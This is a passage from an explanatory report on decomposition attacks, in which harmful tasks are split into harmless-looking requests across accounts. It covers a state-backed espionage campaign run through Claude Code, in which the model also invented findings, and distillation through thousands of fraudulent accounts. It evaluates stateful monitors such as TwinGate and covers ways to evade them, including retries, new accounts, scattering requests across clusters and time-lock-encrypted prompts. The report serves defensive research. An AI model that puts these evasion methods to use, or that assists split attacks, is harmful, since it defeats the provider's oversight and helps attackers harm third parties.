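A bigger reservation is that Kothamasu and colleagues designed every task to be divisible. The 68% therefore measures what happens when a good split exists, not how many harmful tasks have one. They also tested splitting on MT-AgentRisk, an existing collection of 365 tasks that were not designed to be divisible. Splitting raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on these tasks from 33% to 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 45%. The agents refused fewer of these tasks when given them whole, so splitting had less room to help, but the resulting rates are far enough below 68% to make that figure a poor guide to harmful tasks in general.

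Three small models built to classify text as safe or unsafe passed about 97% of the pieces and flagged the rest. With six pieces to a task, a filter that stopped the user at the first flagged piece would interrupt about one task in six if the flags fell at random. Dividing a task more finely can make each piece look safer, but it also gives the filter more chances to flag one.

### Splitting in a real espionage campaign

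Some real misuse involves requests that look harmless even though nobody has cleverly split up the task. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who used its models to obtain remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more deliberate case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had written software that divided each attack into technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation. Claude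 did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The group clearly used splitting, but how far the campaign depended on it is much less clear. The operators also disguised their purpose by telling Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. In a laboratory, researchers could have repeated the same tasks without the cover story to see how many Claude refused. Nobody can do that with the real campaign, or calculate from it a success rate for splitting to compare with those from DecompBench.

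The operators faced practical difficulties. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, including login details that did not work, so they had to check what it told them. Attacking so many targets also took a great many requests, at times several per second. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, but only after the group had launched its campaign. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

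### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, and said it had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, so the details rest on Anthropic's account.

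This is a purer example of splitting than the espionage campaign, because a typical request looked harmless and was. Many were for ordinary help with coding or data analysis. Anthropic wanted to prevent the collection of millions of replies as training material for a competitor. A filter that judged only the content of each prompt would have had little basis for refusing these requests.

The accounts disguised customers in a country where Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, and they spread out the traffic. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

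MiniMax obtained over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. These counts don't show whether the developers got the result they wanted, and Anthropic published no measurement of how much the copied replies improved their models. Anthropic is also not a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips.

Anthropic's report is better evidence on detection. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and many variations on the same prompt exposed the campaigns, and Anthropic discovered MiniMax's while it was still running. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic said that early evidence pointed to a fall of around 90 to 99% in the amount of data that distillers were harvesting. Even a 99% cut to a campaign as large as MiniMax's would leave about 130,000 exchanges, roughly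 the number that Anthropic says DeepSeek made the effort to collect.

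## Can a provider recognise pieces of the same task?

A provider can often recognise the pieces of a task when they all arrive in one conversation, but this is much harder when they come from unconnected accounts. Software can group requests that might serve the same harmful purpose, but ordinary people ask for many of the same pieces, and the provider cannot tell from a request who will combine the answers.

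### Judging a whole conversation

The simplest stateful monitor rereads a conversation whenever the user adds a message, and judges whether the requests so far add up to something harmful. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, tested this on DecomposedHarm, their collection of 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The tasks include answering questions, generating images and acting as an agent. Splitting succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o. A small language model with a carefully written prompt, used as this kind of monitor, achieved a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than OpenAI's o3-mini in the same role, cut costs by 90%, and remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks.

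Recognising the pieces was easy partly because the monitor received every step in a single conversation. If the user had opened a new chat or account for each step, the monitor would have had no record of the earlier ones. The group in Anthropic's espionage case worked in roughly this way.

### Grouping requests across accounts

To find related requests from different accounts, a provider has to search a large store of past traffic quickly. Most designs use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Ordinary embeddings mainly capture topic, but the pieces of one task can be about quite different topics. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone selling fake concert tickets, who might ask about security features on tickets, printing at home, photos for online listings and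 resale sites.

Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to place requests from the same task close together. A second model then judges each new request along with its nearest neighbours. In a store with 50,000 real user queries, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same task about 96% of the time. Adding many unrelated requests would probably have lowered this figure only slightly, but adding five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each query cut it to 77%. Harmful tasks were affected most. In the hardest test, the five embedding models that the researchers compared ranked a request from the same task first for only 51 to 62% of harmful queries, against at least 88% of harmless ones.

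Judging the group introduces further errors. Liao and colleagues tested four models as judges, skipping the search and giving them five genuine pieces of the same task each time. The models still recognised only 62 to 78% of the harmful requests.

Davis Brown, who led the work on Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, has since built a monitor for agents with a different team, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The system first uses an ordinary monitor to give each request a suspicion score, then adds the request to a cluster of similar ones from any account. If several moderately suspicious requests build up in a cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether they form an attack. Because this last step is rare, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

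The researchers hid split cyberattacks in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87% of attacks while interrupting 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every attacking one, detection fell to 66% for the new monitor and 55% for the standard one, at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. In a stream of 272 attacking and 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means interrupting about 400 harmless ones. Real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks.

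Six people also spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack across several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to check neighbouring clusters as well. In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same trick across accounts. Brown and colleagues say the monitor helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

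### TwinGate

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. Their system computes two embeddings for each request. A standard embedding captures its literal meaning, and a specially trained one places requests close together if they serve the same malicious task. If a new request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, which stops popular harmless questions from triggering a block. Otherwise, it searches the specially trained embeddings of earlier requests and blocks the new request if any of them is close enough to its own.

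The dataset contained 3.62 million requests, including pieces of more than 8,600 malicious tasks. The researchers tested TwinGate only on tasks that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of the malicious tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of the harmless requests. The first piece always gets through, since there is nothing yet to match it with. In one test, the first block came on average between the second and third pieces.

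TwinGate also did well against attackers who adapted. An automated attack that succeeded 99% of the time without a defence succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate, or 18% when the attacker knew the system's exact weights. By contrast, a monitor that reread a window of recent requests, much like the one tested on DecomposedHarm, wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. The test was harsh on a design meant for single conversations, but it illustrates how much such a monitor depends on having the right requests grouped together.

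Most of the harmless requests used to test TwinGate came from general collections of instructions and chats. Its low rate of false blocks is therefore weak evidence of how often it would block people who have legitimate reasons to ask for the same things as an attacker.

### Keeping the history

All of these designs need a record of past requests, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. Some customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an alternative in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud account,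 Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it, and any warnings go to the customer.

OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually for customers whose data it does not retain. The new system would look for patterns across interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

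Arrangements like Anthropic's should help a bank discover that somebody has stolen an employee's login. They are less useful if the customer is the attacker, since the warnings go to the customer. An attacker could also wait more than 30 days between pieces of the task, or send them to different providers.

### Two worlds that look the same

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a basic problem that would remain even if a provider kept a complete and permanent record. The paper assumes that an attacker can send requests through accounts the provider cannot connect, and can combine the answers elsewhere.

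Suppose that a forbidden task needs three answers, and that three accounts each ask for one of them. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on a laptop, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who never meet. The wording, order and timing of the requests, and everything else the provider can observe about the accounts, are the same in both cases.

The provider may use any decision rule, with unlimited computing power and access to the whole history. When the first request arrives, the rule's input is the same in both worlds, so its decision is the same (assuming the same random draws in both if the rule involves chance). The histories therefore still match when the second request arrives, so the second decision is also the same, and likewise the third. No rule based on this record can distinguish the two worlds. If the rule allows all three requests, the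 attacker completes the task in the first world and nobody completes it in the second.

Analysing the requests more deeply does not help. The provider could draft the answers and inspect them, or examine the model's internal activity, but it would compute all of this from the same requests, so it would get the same results in both worlds.

The argument proves that the two worlds can look identical, but not that they are equally likely. If a provider knew that a certain pattern nearly always came from attackers, it could block that pattern and make few mistakes. The protection possible therefore depends on how many ordinary users want the same pieces, and on whether anything about their accounts distinguishes them from attackers.

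### The price of blocking a piece

Sun and colleagues first consider an attacker who gets one attempt at each piece and whose requests look just like those of ordinary users who want the same pieces. Blocking one piece is enough to stop a task, so the provider should choose the piece that the fewest ordinary users ask for. Let D be the number of ordinary requests for that piece, added up over all the protected tasks, and let B be the number of ordinary requests that the provider is willing to block. If no two tasks share a piece, the lowest rate of attack success that any rule can guarantee for every task is

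max(0, 1 − B/D).

For example, if there is one task and 20 ordinary users want its least popular piece, the provider must refuse all 20 to stop every attack. If it is willing to refuse only five on average, it can stop a quarter of attacks by blocking that piece at random a quarter of the time.

In the paper's main dataset, stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 ordinary requests (17.5%). If the provider could block at most 1% of ordinary requests, or about 114, attacks would still succeed 94% of the time.

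The provider can do much better if ordinary users of a piece keep returning through established accounts while attackers use new ones. It can then allow the accounts it recognises and block new ones from that piece. For the same requests, Sun and colleagues calculate that this could stop every one-attempt attack while blocking only about 0.8% of ordinary requests. They also tried hundreds of less clear-cut arrangements. With a 1% limit on false blocks, attackers typically still succeeded about 80% of the time against a rule blocking new accounts. A service for a few hundred long-standing business customers is probably closer to the favourable case than a free chatbot with new users every minute.

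Retries undermine this defence. If the provider blocks only an account's first request for the piece, the attacker can ask again. If it blocks repeat requests too, it also blocks real newcomers who try again, and each of those refusals counts towards the limit on false blocks. In the favourable case, with that limit at 1% of ordinary requests, the lowest attack success rate the provider can achieve rises from zero to 37% when everyone can make two attempts, and to 92% with sixteen.

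This result depends on counting every blocked request. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts each ordinary user's task once, and only if every attempt fails. On that measure, the number of retries makes no difference. In theory, then, retries would not hurt a provider that was willing to turn the same people away for good, as long as it refused the chosen piece every time, regardless of wording or account. Real monitors are seldom that consistent, because a new wording or a new account can change the score and give the attacker another chance.

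### What a 1% chance of blocking achieves

Suppose a task has four necessary pieces and the monitor blocks each request with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. All four pieces get through with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the attacker can retry each piece once, a piece fails only when the monitor blocks both attempts, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The whole task then gets through with probability 0.9999⁴, or about 99.96%.

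For n pieces, R attempts at each and a blocking probability of b, the chance of success is (1 − b^R)^n. With four pieces, this gives:

| Chance of blocking each request | One attempt per piece | Two attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 10% | 66% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 6% | 32% | 88% |

If the monitor cannot distinguish the attacker from ordinary users who want the same pieces, it blocks requests from both at the same rate. In the bottom row, the service therefore refuses half of these users' requests and still fails to stop most attackers who can make five attempts.

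If each piece has a 1% chance of being blocked, the attacker succeeds 82% of the time with 20 pieces, compared with 96% with four. Allowing one retry per piece raises the 82% to 99.8%. Retries help less if the blocks are not independent, for instance because the monitor recognises a reworded version of a request it has already refused.

### Testing ten policies

To test the theory, Sun and colleagues built synthetic programming tasks related to cybersecurity. A task qualified only if commercial models refused it when asked directly, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and the protected service answered every piece when sent separately. Automatic tests checked that each piece worked and that the pieces worked together. The main dataset has 91 tasks, split into a total of 365 pieces.

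For these pieces, the researchers also produced 11,393 matched benign requests, which ask for the same function in a harmless setting and whose answers pass the same tests. They repeatedly changed which request supplied the attacker's answer and which belonged to ordinary users, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising a writing style. To count as usable, a policy could block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

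The ten policies included one with no defence, and versions of TwinGate, the clustering monitor and the DecomposedHarm monitor. Another had an unfair advantage, because the researchers told it exactly which piece each request would supply. These are some of the results when the attacker had one attempt at each piece:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
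| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor that rereads related earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Comparison with a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

None of the ten policies stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. The best policy that stayed within them, a monitor that reread earlier requests, stopped only about one attack in forty. A policy with perfect recognition stopped every attack, but only by treating all users as one person and refusing more than a fifth of the matched requests. When the same policy kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no ordinary users but missed every attacker who used a new account for each piece.

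The monitors' scores show why better recognition would not be enough. When comparing a request for a relevant piece with an unrelated request, five of the eight scoring methods ranked the relevant one as more suspicious at least 96% of the time. But after the researchers removed a stock opening that appeared only in the benign requests, all eight did little better than chance at telling an attacker's request from a matched benign one.

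Retries weakened the defences, as the theory predicts. In a separate check that the benchmark could detect a working defence, two of the monitors kept average attack success below 9% on the first attempt, but it rose to about 99% after one retry. On 11 task families new to the defences, with many matched requests in the traffic, attackers beat every policy within the limits at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

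TwinGate's result is hard to compare with its earlier success because the new requests were long programming specifications, and the version in the main comparison received only the first 64 tokens of each. Sun and colleagues corrected this cutoff in a follow-up test and still found no useful setting within both limits. The language models used as judges were also small, with 2 billion parameters. Larger ones might recognise pieces more accurately, but the policy with perfect recognition had the same underlying problem.

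The bigger uncertainty is how often ordinary users ask for the pieces of a harmful task. The researchers created the matched requests themselves, and there is no public data on how common such requests are. When the traffic contained only one matched request for each of the attacker's, two monitors held attack success to 40% and 65% on the first attempt, but it rose to 84% and 100% with five attempts. A provider may therefore have a better chance of blocking a task if almost nobody else asks for one of its pieces.

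### Evidence from outside the requests

The theorem covers everything a provider can work out from the requests and accounts it observes. It does not rule out defences that use other evidence or limit what users can do with the answers. For comparison, Sun and colleagues included an imaginary policy based on knowledge of who would combine the answers. It stopped every attack and blocked no ordinary requests.

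Verified identity comes closest to showing a provider which accounts belong to the same person. If each person could have only one account, all the pieces of an attacker's task would appear in one account's history, where monitors work much better. Verification would not reveal that two verified people were working together, and honest users would lose some privacy.

A provider could also raise the cost of opening new accounts. At $10 each, four accounts for a four-piece task would cost $40, and the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted in the distillation campaigns would cost $240,000. Neither sum would deter a well-funded group. Delaying new accounts' access to sensitive functions might be more effective, because an attacker who needed a new account after every block could no longer retry within minutes.

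Delayed checks can use evidence that did not exist when the request arrived, such as a victim's report or a payment record that connects two accounts. The provider can then ban the accounts, but the attacker keeps any answers already released. Holding back sensitive answers until a check is complete would prevent this, but it would also make every honest user of those functions wait.

The remaining option is to control where the answers can go, so that users cannot combine them in private. A provider could keep sensitive outputs in a restricted workspace where users can run them but not copy them out. Combining the outputs would then require a request, which the provider could refuse. This works much better for code and data than for written advice, which users can read and remember.

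## Is hiding a computation easier than detecting it, in principle?

Hiding a computation is easier than detecting it when a checker has to judge every request correctly from the request alone. Detection is easier when the forbidden work is large, has to stay secret and consists of pieces that are themselves violations, because a random check then needs to find only one of them. If the work is split into permitted queries, no single piece is a violation, so splitting favours hiding unless the rule also covers the queries taken together.

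### Why no program can judge every program

No cloud company can build software that reads any program a customer submits and always decides correctly whether it would erase somebody else's files. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. A perfect checker for erasing files would solve Turing's problem, because for any program A we could write a new program that runs A in isolation and erases somebody else's files if, and only if, A stops. Checking whether the new program erases files would then show whether A stops.

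Henry Gordon Rice extended this argument to behaviour in general in his 1951 dissertation. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "erase".

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied the theorem to AI services. Chatbots accept programs and program-like instructions as prompts and write programs in reply. A filter that judges prompts and replies by what they would do, not just by their wording, therefore cannot always be right.

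As the paper acknowledges, the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. If every job must end within an hour, the cloud company can run the program for an hour in isolation and observe what it does. The company can also choose to reject every program it cannot prove safe, which would block all harmful programs but also some harmless ones. A careful whitelist works like this, so Rice's theorem is mainly a warning that honest users will have some harmless programs rejected. Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour is hard in practice too, especially when the programmers are trying to evade detection.

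### Replies in code

The same paper has a second argument that does apply to real systems with short prompts and replies. Suppose a filter examines only the model's replies, and the user can tell the model to write in code. For any forbidden reply and any permitted one of the same length, some code turns the first into the second. Because the filter cannot determine which code the user has, it must block either everything or nothing if it is required to block forbidden content in every form.

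In the most extreme version of splitting, the service can give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time, and the service returns each bit as one of the two permitted words. A text of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 16,000 queries. Every reply is permitted, and joining the replies takes almost no computing.

Both versions require a model that can apply the code accurately, which in 2023 often meant giving it extra tools. They also assume that nobody checks the prompts, where the instructions for the code would appear. The strict result does not cover a filter that reads prompts and replies together.

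Glukhov and colleagues call the general tactic of combining permitted replies a mosaic prompt, and they point out that it helps a user only when the replies contain information or work that the user lacked. A user could assemble any forbidden text by asking a service for single letters, but someone who knew which letters to ask for, and in what order, would already have the text.

### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

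*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that do read the prompt. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. More processors do not speed up the solving, because each step needs the result of the one before.

In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number n, and keeps the remainder, doing this t times in a row. Anyone who knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give n can take a shortcut. For example, if the solver starts from 2 with n = 77 and t = 10, the final result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the shortcut is still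 easy, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do every squaring.

An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request, and can make the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. Programs that generate text make random choices as they write. The attacker replaces those choices with the bits, which produces an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

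Other theorems in the paper show that even a filter with far more computing power than the model fails if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or holds the private key that matches a public encryption key. Filtering the model's answers can also fail when the harm they would do is too hard to work out from the text.

These proofs show that such models exist, but not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues designed the model to decode the hidden requests, and they acknowledge that it is contrived. They defend studying contrived cases by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in which the thief exploited a weakness that people had considered theoretical. A company that screens prompts for an untrusted model built by somebody else has more reason to worry than one that trained the model itself.

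The main proof also depends on the filter being much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary. That is reasonable for a filter that checks every prompt, but a provider could run a slower check on a few of them. If checking a prompt costs as much as answering it, checking 1% of prompts adds 1% to the computing bill, and the time-lock proof does not apply to a check that slow. The proofs that use secret keys still apply, unless the checker can look inside the model, where the key is.

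### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that the computer's owner cannot read. In a simple version, a user who wants to add 20 and 30 on somebody else's computer adds a secret 700 to the first number and a secret 400 to the second, and sends 720 and 430. The computer returns their sum, 1,150. The user subtracts the two secret numbers, which total 1,100, and gets 50.

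In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that permits unlimited additions and multiplications on encrypted data. These two operations are enough for any computation because they can produce a NAND gate, and NAND gates can form any logic circuit. If a and b are bits, 1 + ab is 2 when both are 1 and 1 otherwise, so its remainder when divided by 2 is the NAND of a and b.

The machine's owner then handles only encrypted inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Users can also hide which program they are running by encrypting it and supplying it as data to a general-purpose program. The owner still knows how much data arrived, how long the job ran and how many operations it took. Encryption can therefore defeat a rule on the content of jobs, but a rule on their size still works.

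Computing on encrypted data is also much slower, by a factor that depends on the scheme, the hardware and the task. Rough estimates for ordinary processors range from a thousand to a million. At a factor of 10,000, a training run that takes ten thousand H100s twelve days would take them about 320 years. Researchers have run small language models this way, so encryption is a more realistic threat to rules on short inference jobs than to rules on large training runs. Some newer chips, including the H100, can instead keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. This slows the computation far less, but the user has to trust the chip's design and its maker.

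A whitelist can exclude encrypted jobs. The owner could reject such a job without knowing what the data meant, because the job would not match any listed program with readable inputs. Some honest customers, such as hospitals, would lose a way to protect their records.

### How permitted totals reveal one person's salary

Statistical offices faced the problem of splitting long before AI companies did. They want to publish totals and averages without revealing anything about individuals, and each table can be harmless while several together are not. Suppose a small company has five employees:

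| Employee | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Sales | $34,000 |
| Beth | Sales | $41,000 |
| Carl | Design | $38,000 |
| Dina | Design | $47,000 |
| Ewa | Legal | $72,000 |

A company keeps individual salaries secret but will give anyone the total for a group of three or more. A user asks for the total for all staff, which is $232,000, and then the total for everyone outside the legal department, which is $160,000. Both requests follow the rule, but the difference of $72,000 is the salary of Ewa, the only person in the legal department. Dwork and Roth (2014) call this a differencing attack in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

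The company might respond by refusing to give the total for any group that differs from an earlier one by a single person. The user can get around this with three requests. Amir, Beth and Ewa earn $147,000 together, Carl, Dina and Ewa earn $157,000, and the four employees other than Ewa earn $160,000. No two of these groups differ by only one person. But adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives $144,000, which is twice Ewa's salary.

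### Reconstructing a whole database

Slightly inaccurate answers would make this subtraction less reliable, but they do not prevent larger attacks. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker can ask how many people in any group have the bit set to 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to E.

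Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the first of the two attacks in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*. The attacker asks about every possible group, then considers every possible list of secret bits and discards any that conflicts with an answer by more than E. The true list always remains, and any other list that remains is wrong about at most 4E people. If a list were wrong about more than 4E people, it would make the same kind of mistake about more than 2E of them, for instance by giving them a 0 instead of a 1. For the group containing exactly those people, the list's count would then differ from the true count by more than 2E. But both counts must be within E of the published answer, so they can differ by at most 2E.

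If answers are wrong by up to 5% of n, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the bits, but this takes 2^n questions, or about 10^30 for a hundred people. The second attack, which asks about randomly chosen groups, is practical because the number of questions it needs is only proportional to n. It requires errors well below the square root of n. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers that are off by a handful of people would expose nearly everyone. A random sample already has errors of about the square root of n, and Cynthia Dwork's *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* notes that statisticians would ideally like the errors added for privacy to be smaller than that.

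The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, under weaker safeguards than it applied to individual records, because it considered totals safer. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of them from the Bureau, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct individual records of location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 97 million people, an outsider could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstructed records were exactly right, with age given in ranges.

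These differed slightly from the original census answers because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas to protect them. To test critics' claim that reconstruction is little better than guessing, Abowd and colleagues looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their census block. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for all of them, but the attack was correct about 95% of the time for 3.4 million such people.

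### Checking past queries

A database could keep a record of past queries and refuse any new one that would complete a disclosure. For exact totals of numbers that could take any value, simple algebra can show whether some combination isolates one person. The task becomes harder when the possible values are restricted. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives the example of three published totals:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1.

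There are many solutions if the values can be any numbers, but only one if each must be 0 or 1, with w and z equal to 1 and x and y equal to 0. The totals together then reveal every value, though each looks harmless alone. In 2000 Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that no fast method can audit such totals in general unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. When users can write more complex queries, Dwork and Roth warn that there may be no procedure at all for deciding whether two queries form a differencing attack.

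Even a perfect auditor can reveal information by refusing to answer. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a user learns that three people's values add up to 15 and then asks for the highest. The auditor refuses because the answer would reveal somebody's value. That is true only if the highest value is 5, because then all three values must be 5. A highest value of 7, for example, would not show who had it or how the other two shared the remaining 8. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three values are 5.

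The auditor can fix this by deciding without looking at the actual data. It refuses a query if any database consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. Users could predict the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. But the auditor would refuse to give the highest value whenever it had given a total of 15, even for the many sets of values that were never at risk.

AI services face a version of this problem. If a provider refuses a request only because of earlier ones, an evader learns that the provider has connected them. Someone testing several accounts could use such refusals to find out which ones the provider considers related.

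### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy limits what all the answers together can reveal, so nobody has to recognise an attack. The database adds random errors to each answer, large enough that one person's record has little effect on it. Let D and D′ be databases that differ only in one person's record. For any set S of possible answers, the guarantee is

Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S].

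If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The ε values add up across answers, so ten answers at 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. An office can set a limit on the total and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

With a fixed budget, the office can give a few accurate answers or many less accurate ones. With the usual method, a count at ε = 0.1 is off by ten people on average. To get 100 answers from a budget of 1, the office must lower ε to 0.01 for each, which raises the average error to 100 people. If the office added fresh random error to each answer without a budget, users could repeat a question and average the answers to remove most of the error. Reusing the first answer would not prevent this, because users could reword the question.

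Differential privacy is widely used. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed it successfully, but that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to assess. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the agency's advice on assessing them. When Abowd and colleagues compared the available protections for the 2020 census, only the Bureau's new system, which uses differential privacy, both defeated reconstruction and kept the data accurate enough for drawing electoral districts.

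All users of the database share one budget, so opening more accounts does not help an attacker. An AI provider could set a similar shared budget for dangerous subjects, but honest users would soon exhaust it.

Random errors also do more damage in a chatbot's answers than in statistics. A count that is off by ten may still be useful, but a program with ten wrong lines usually is not. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues propose randomising a model's responses to limit the total leakage, and prove that this too makes the answers less useful. Differential privacy also relies on a clear definition of harm, namely the effect of one person's record. Removing any single record from a language model would not make its knowledge of biology safe.

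Budgets suit rules on compute much better because, like the weekly cap on the student's chip time, they only require the provider to add up operations and know which jobs belong to the same customer.

### A cheater who must never be caught

So far the checker has had to judge every request. An inspector who only needs to make cheating a bad bet has an easier task. Suppose that a fraction p of a company's records are violations, and an inspector examines n of them at random. The chance that all n are innocent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

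1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the records are violations, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of about 95%. The number needed rises as violations become rarer:

| Share of records that are violations | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The total number of records hardly affects how many checks are needed. Three hundred checks work about as well on a hundred million jobs as on a hundred thousand if the share of violations is the same.

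A cheater who needs a fixed number of violations could lower p by hiding them among more honest jobs. The inspector can respond by checking a fixed share of all jobs. If that share is 1%, one forbidden job has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but 300 have only about a 5% chance of all escaping. Dividing the work into more pieces therefore makes detection more likely if each piece is itself a violation.

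The calculation assumes that the cheater cannot predict or influence which records the inspector chooses, or alter them afterwards. It also assumes that the inspector recognises every violation. If the inspector misses half of them, the chance of detecting a violation with 300 checks at p = 1% falls from 95% to 78%. If one innocent record in a thousand looks suspicious, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, so an inspector needs a way to investigate before accusing anybody.

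In 2007, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced to cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not to be caught. In one of their designs, the first party prepares several copies of an encrypted program, and the second opens and checks all but one, chosen at random. If the first party tampers with one of ten copies, it escapes detection only about a tenth of the time. This method takes much less work than making cheating impossible.

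How likely detection has to be depends on the penalty. If G is the gain from cheating, L is the loss when caught and q is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

q × L > G.

A company that would gain $100 million and risk losing $1 billion is deterred once q exceeds 10%. At a violation rate of 1%, that takes only 11 checks. But even certain detection won't deter someone who would gain $1,000 and risks only a $10 account. The EU's maximum fine for large companies is 3% of global turnover, so the fine alone also can't deter a large company that would gain more than that by breaking the rules.

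### Disguise adds work

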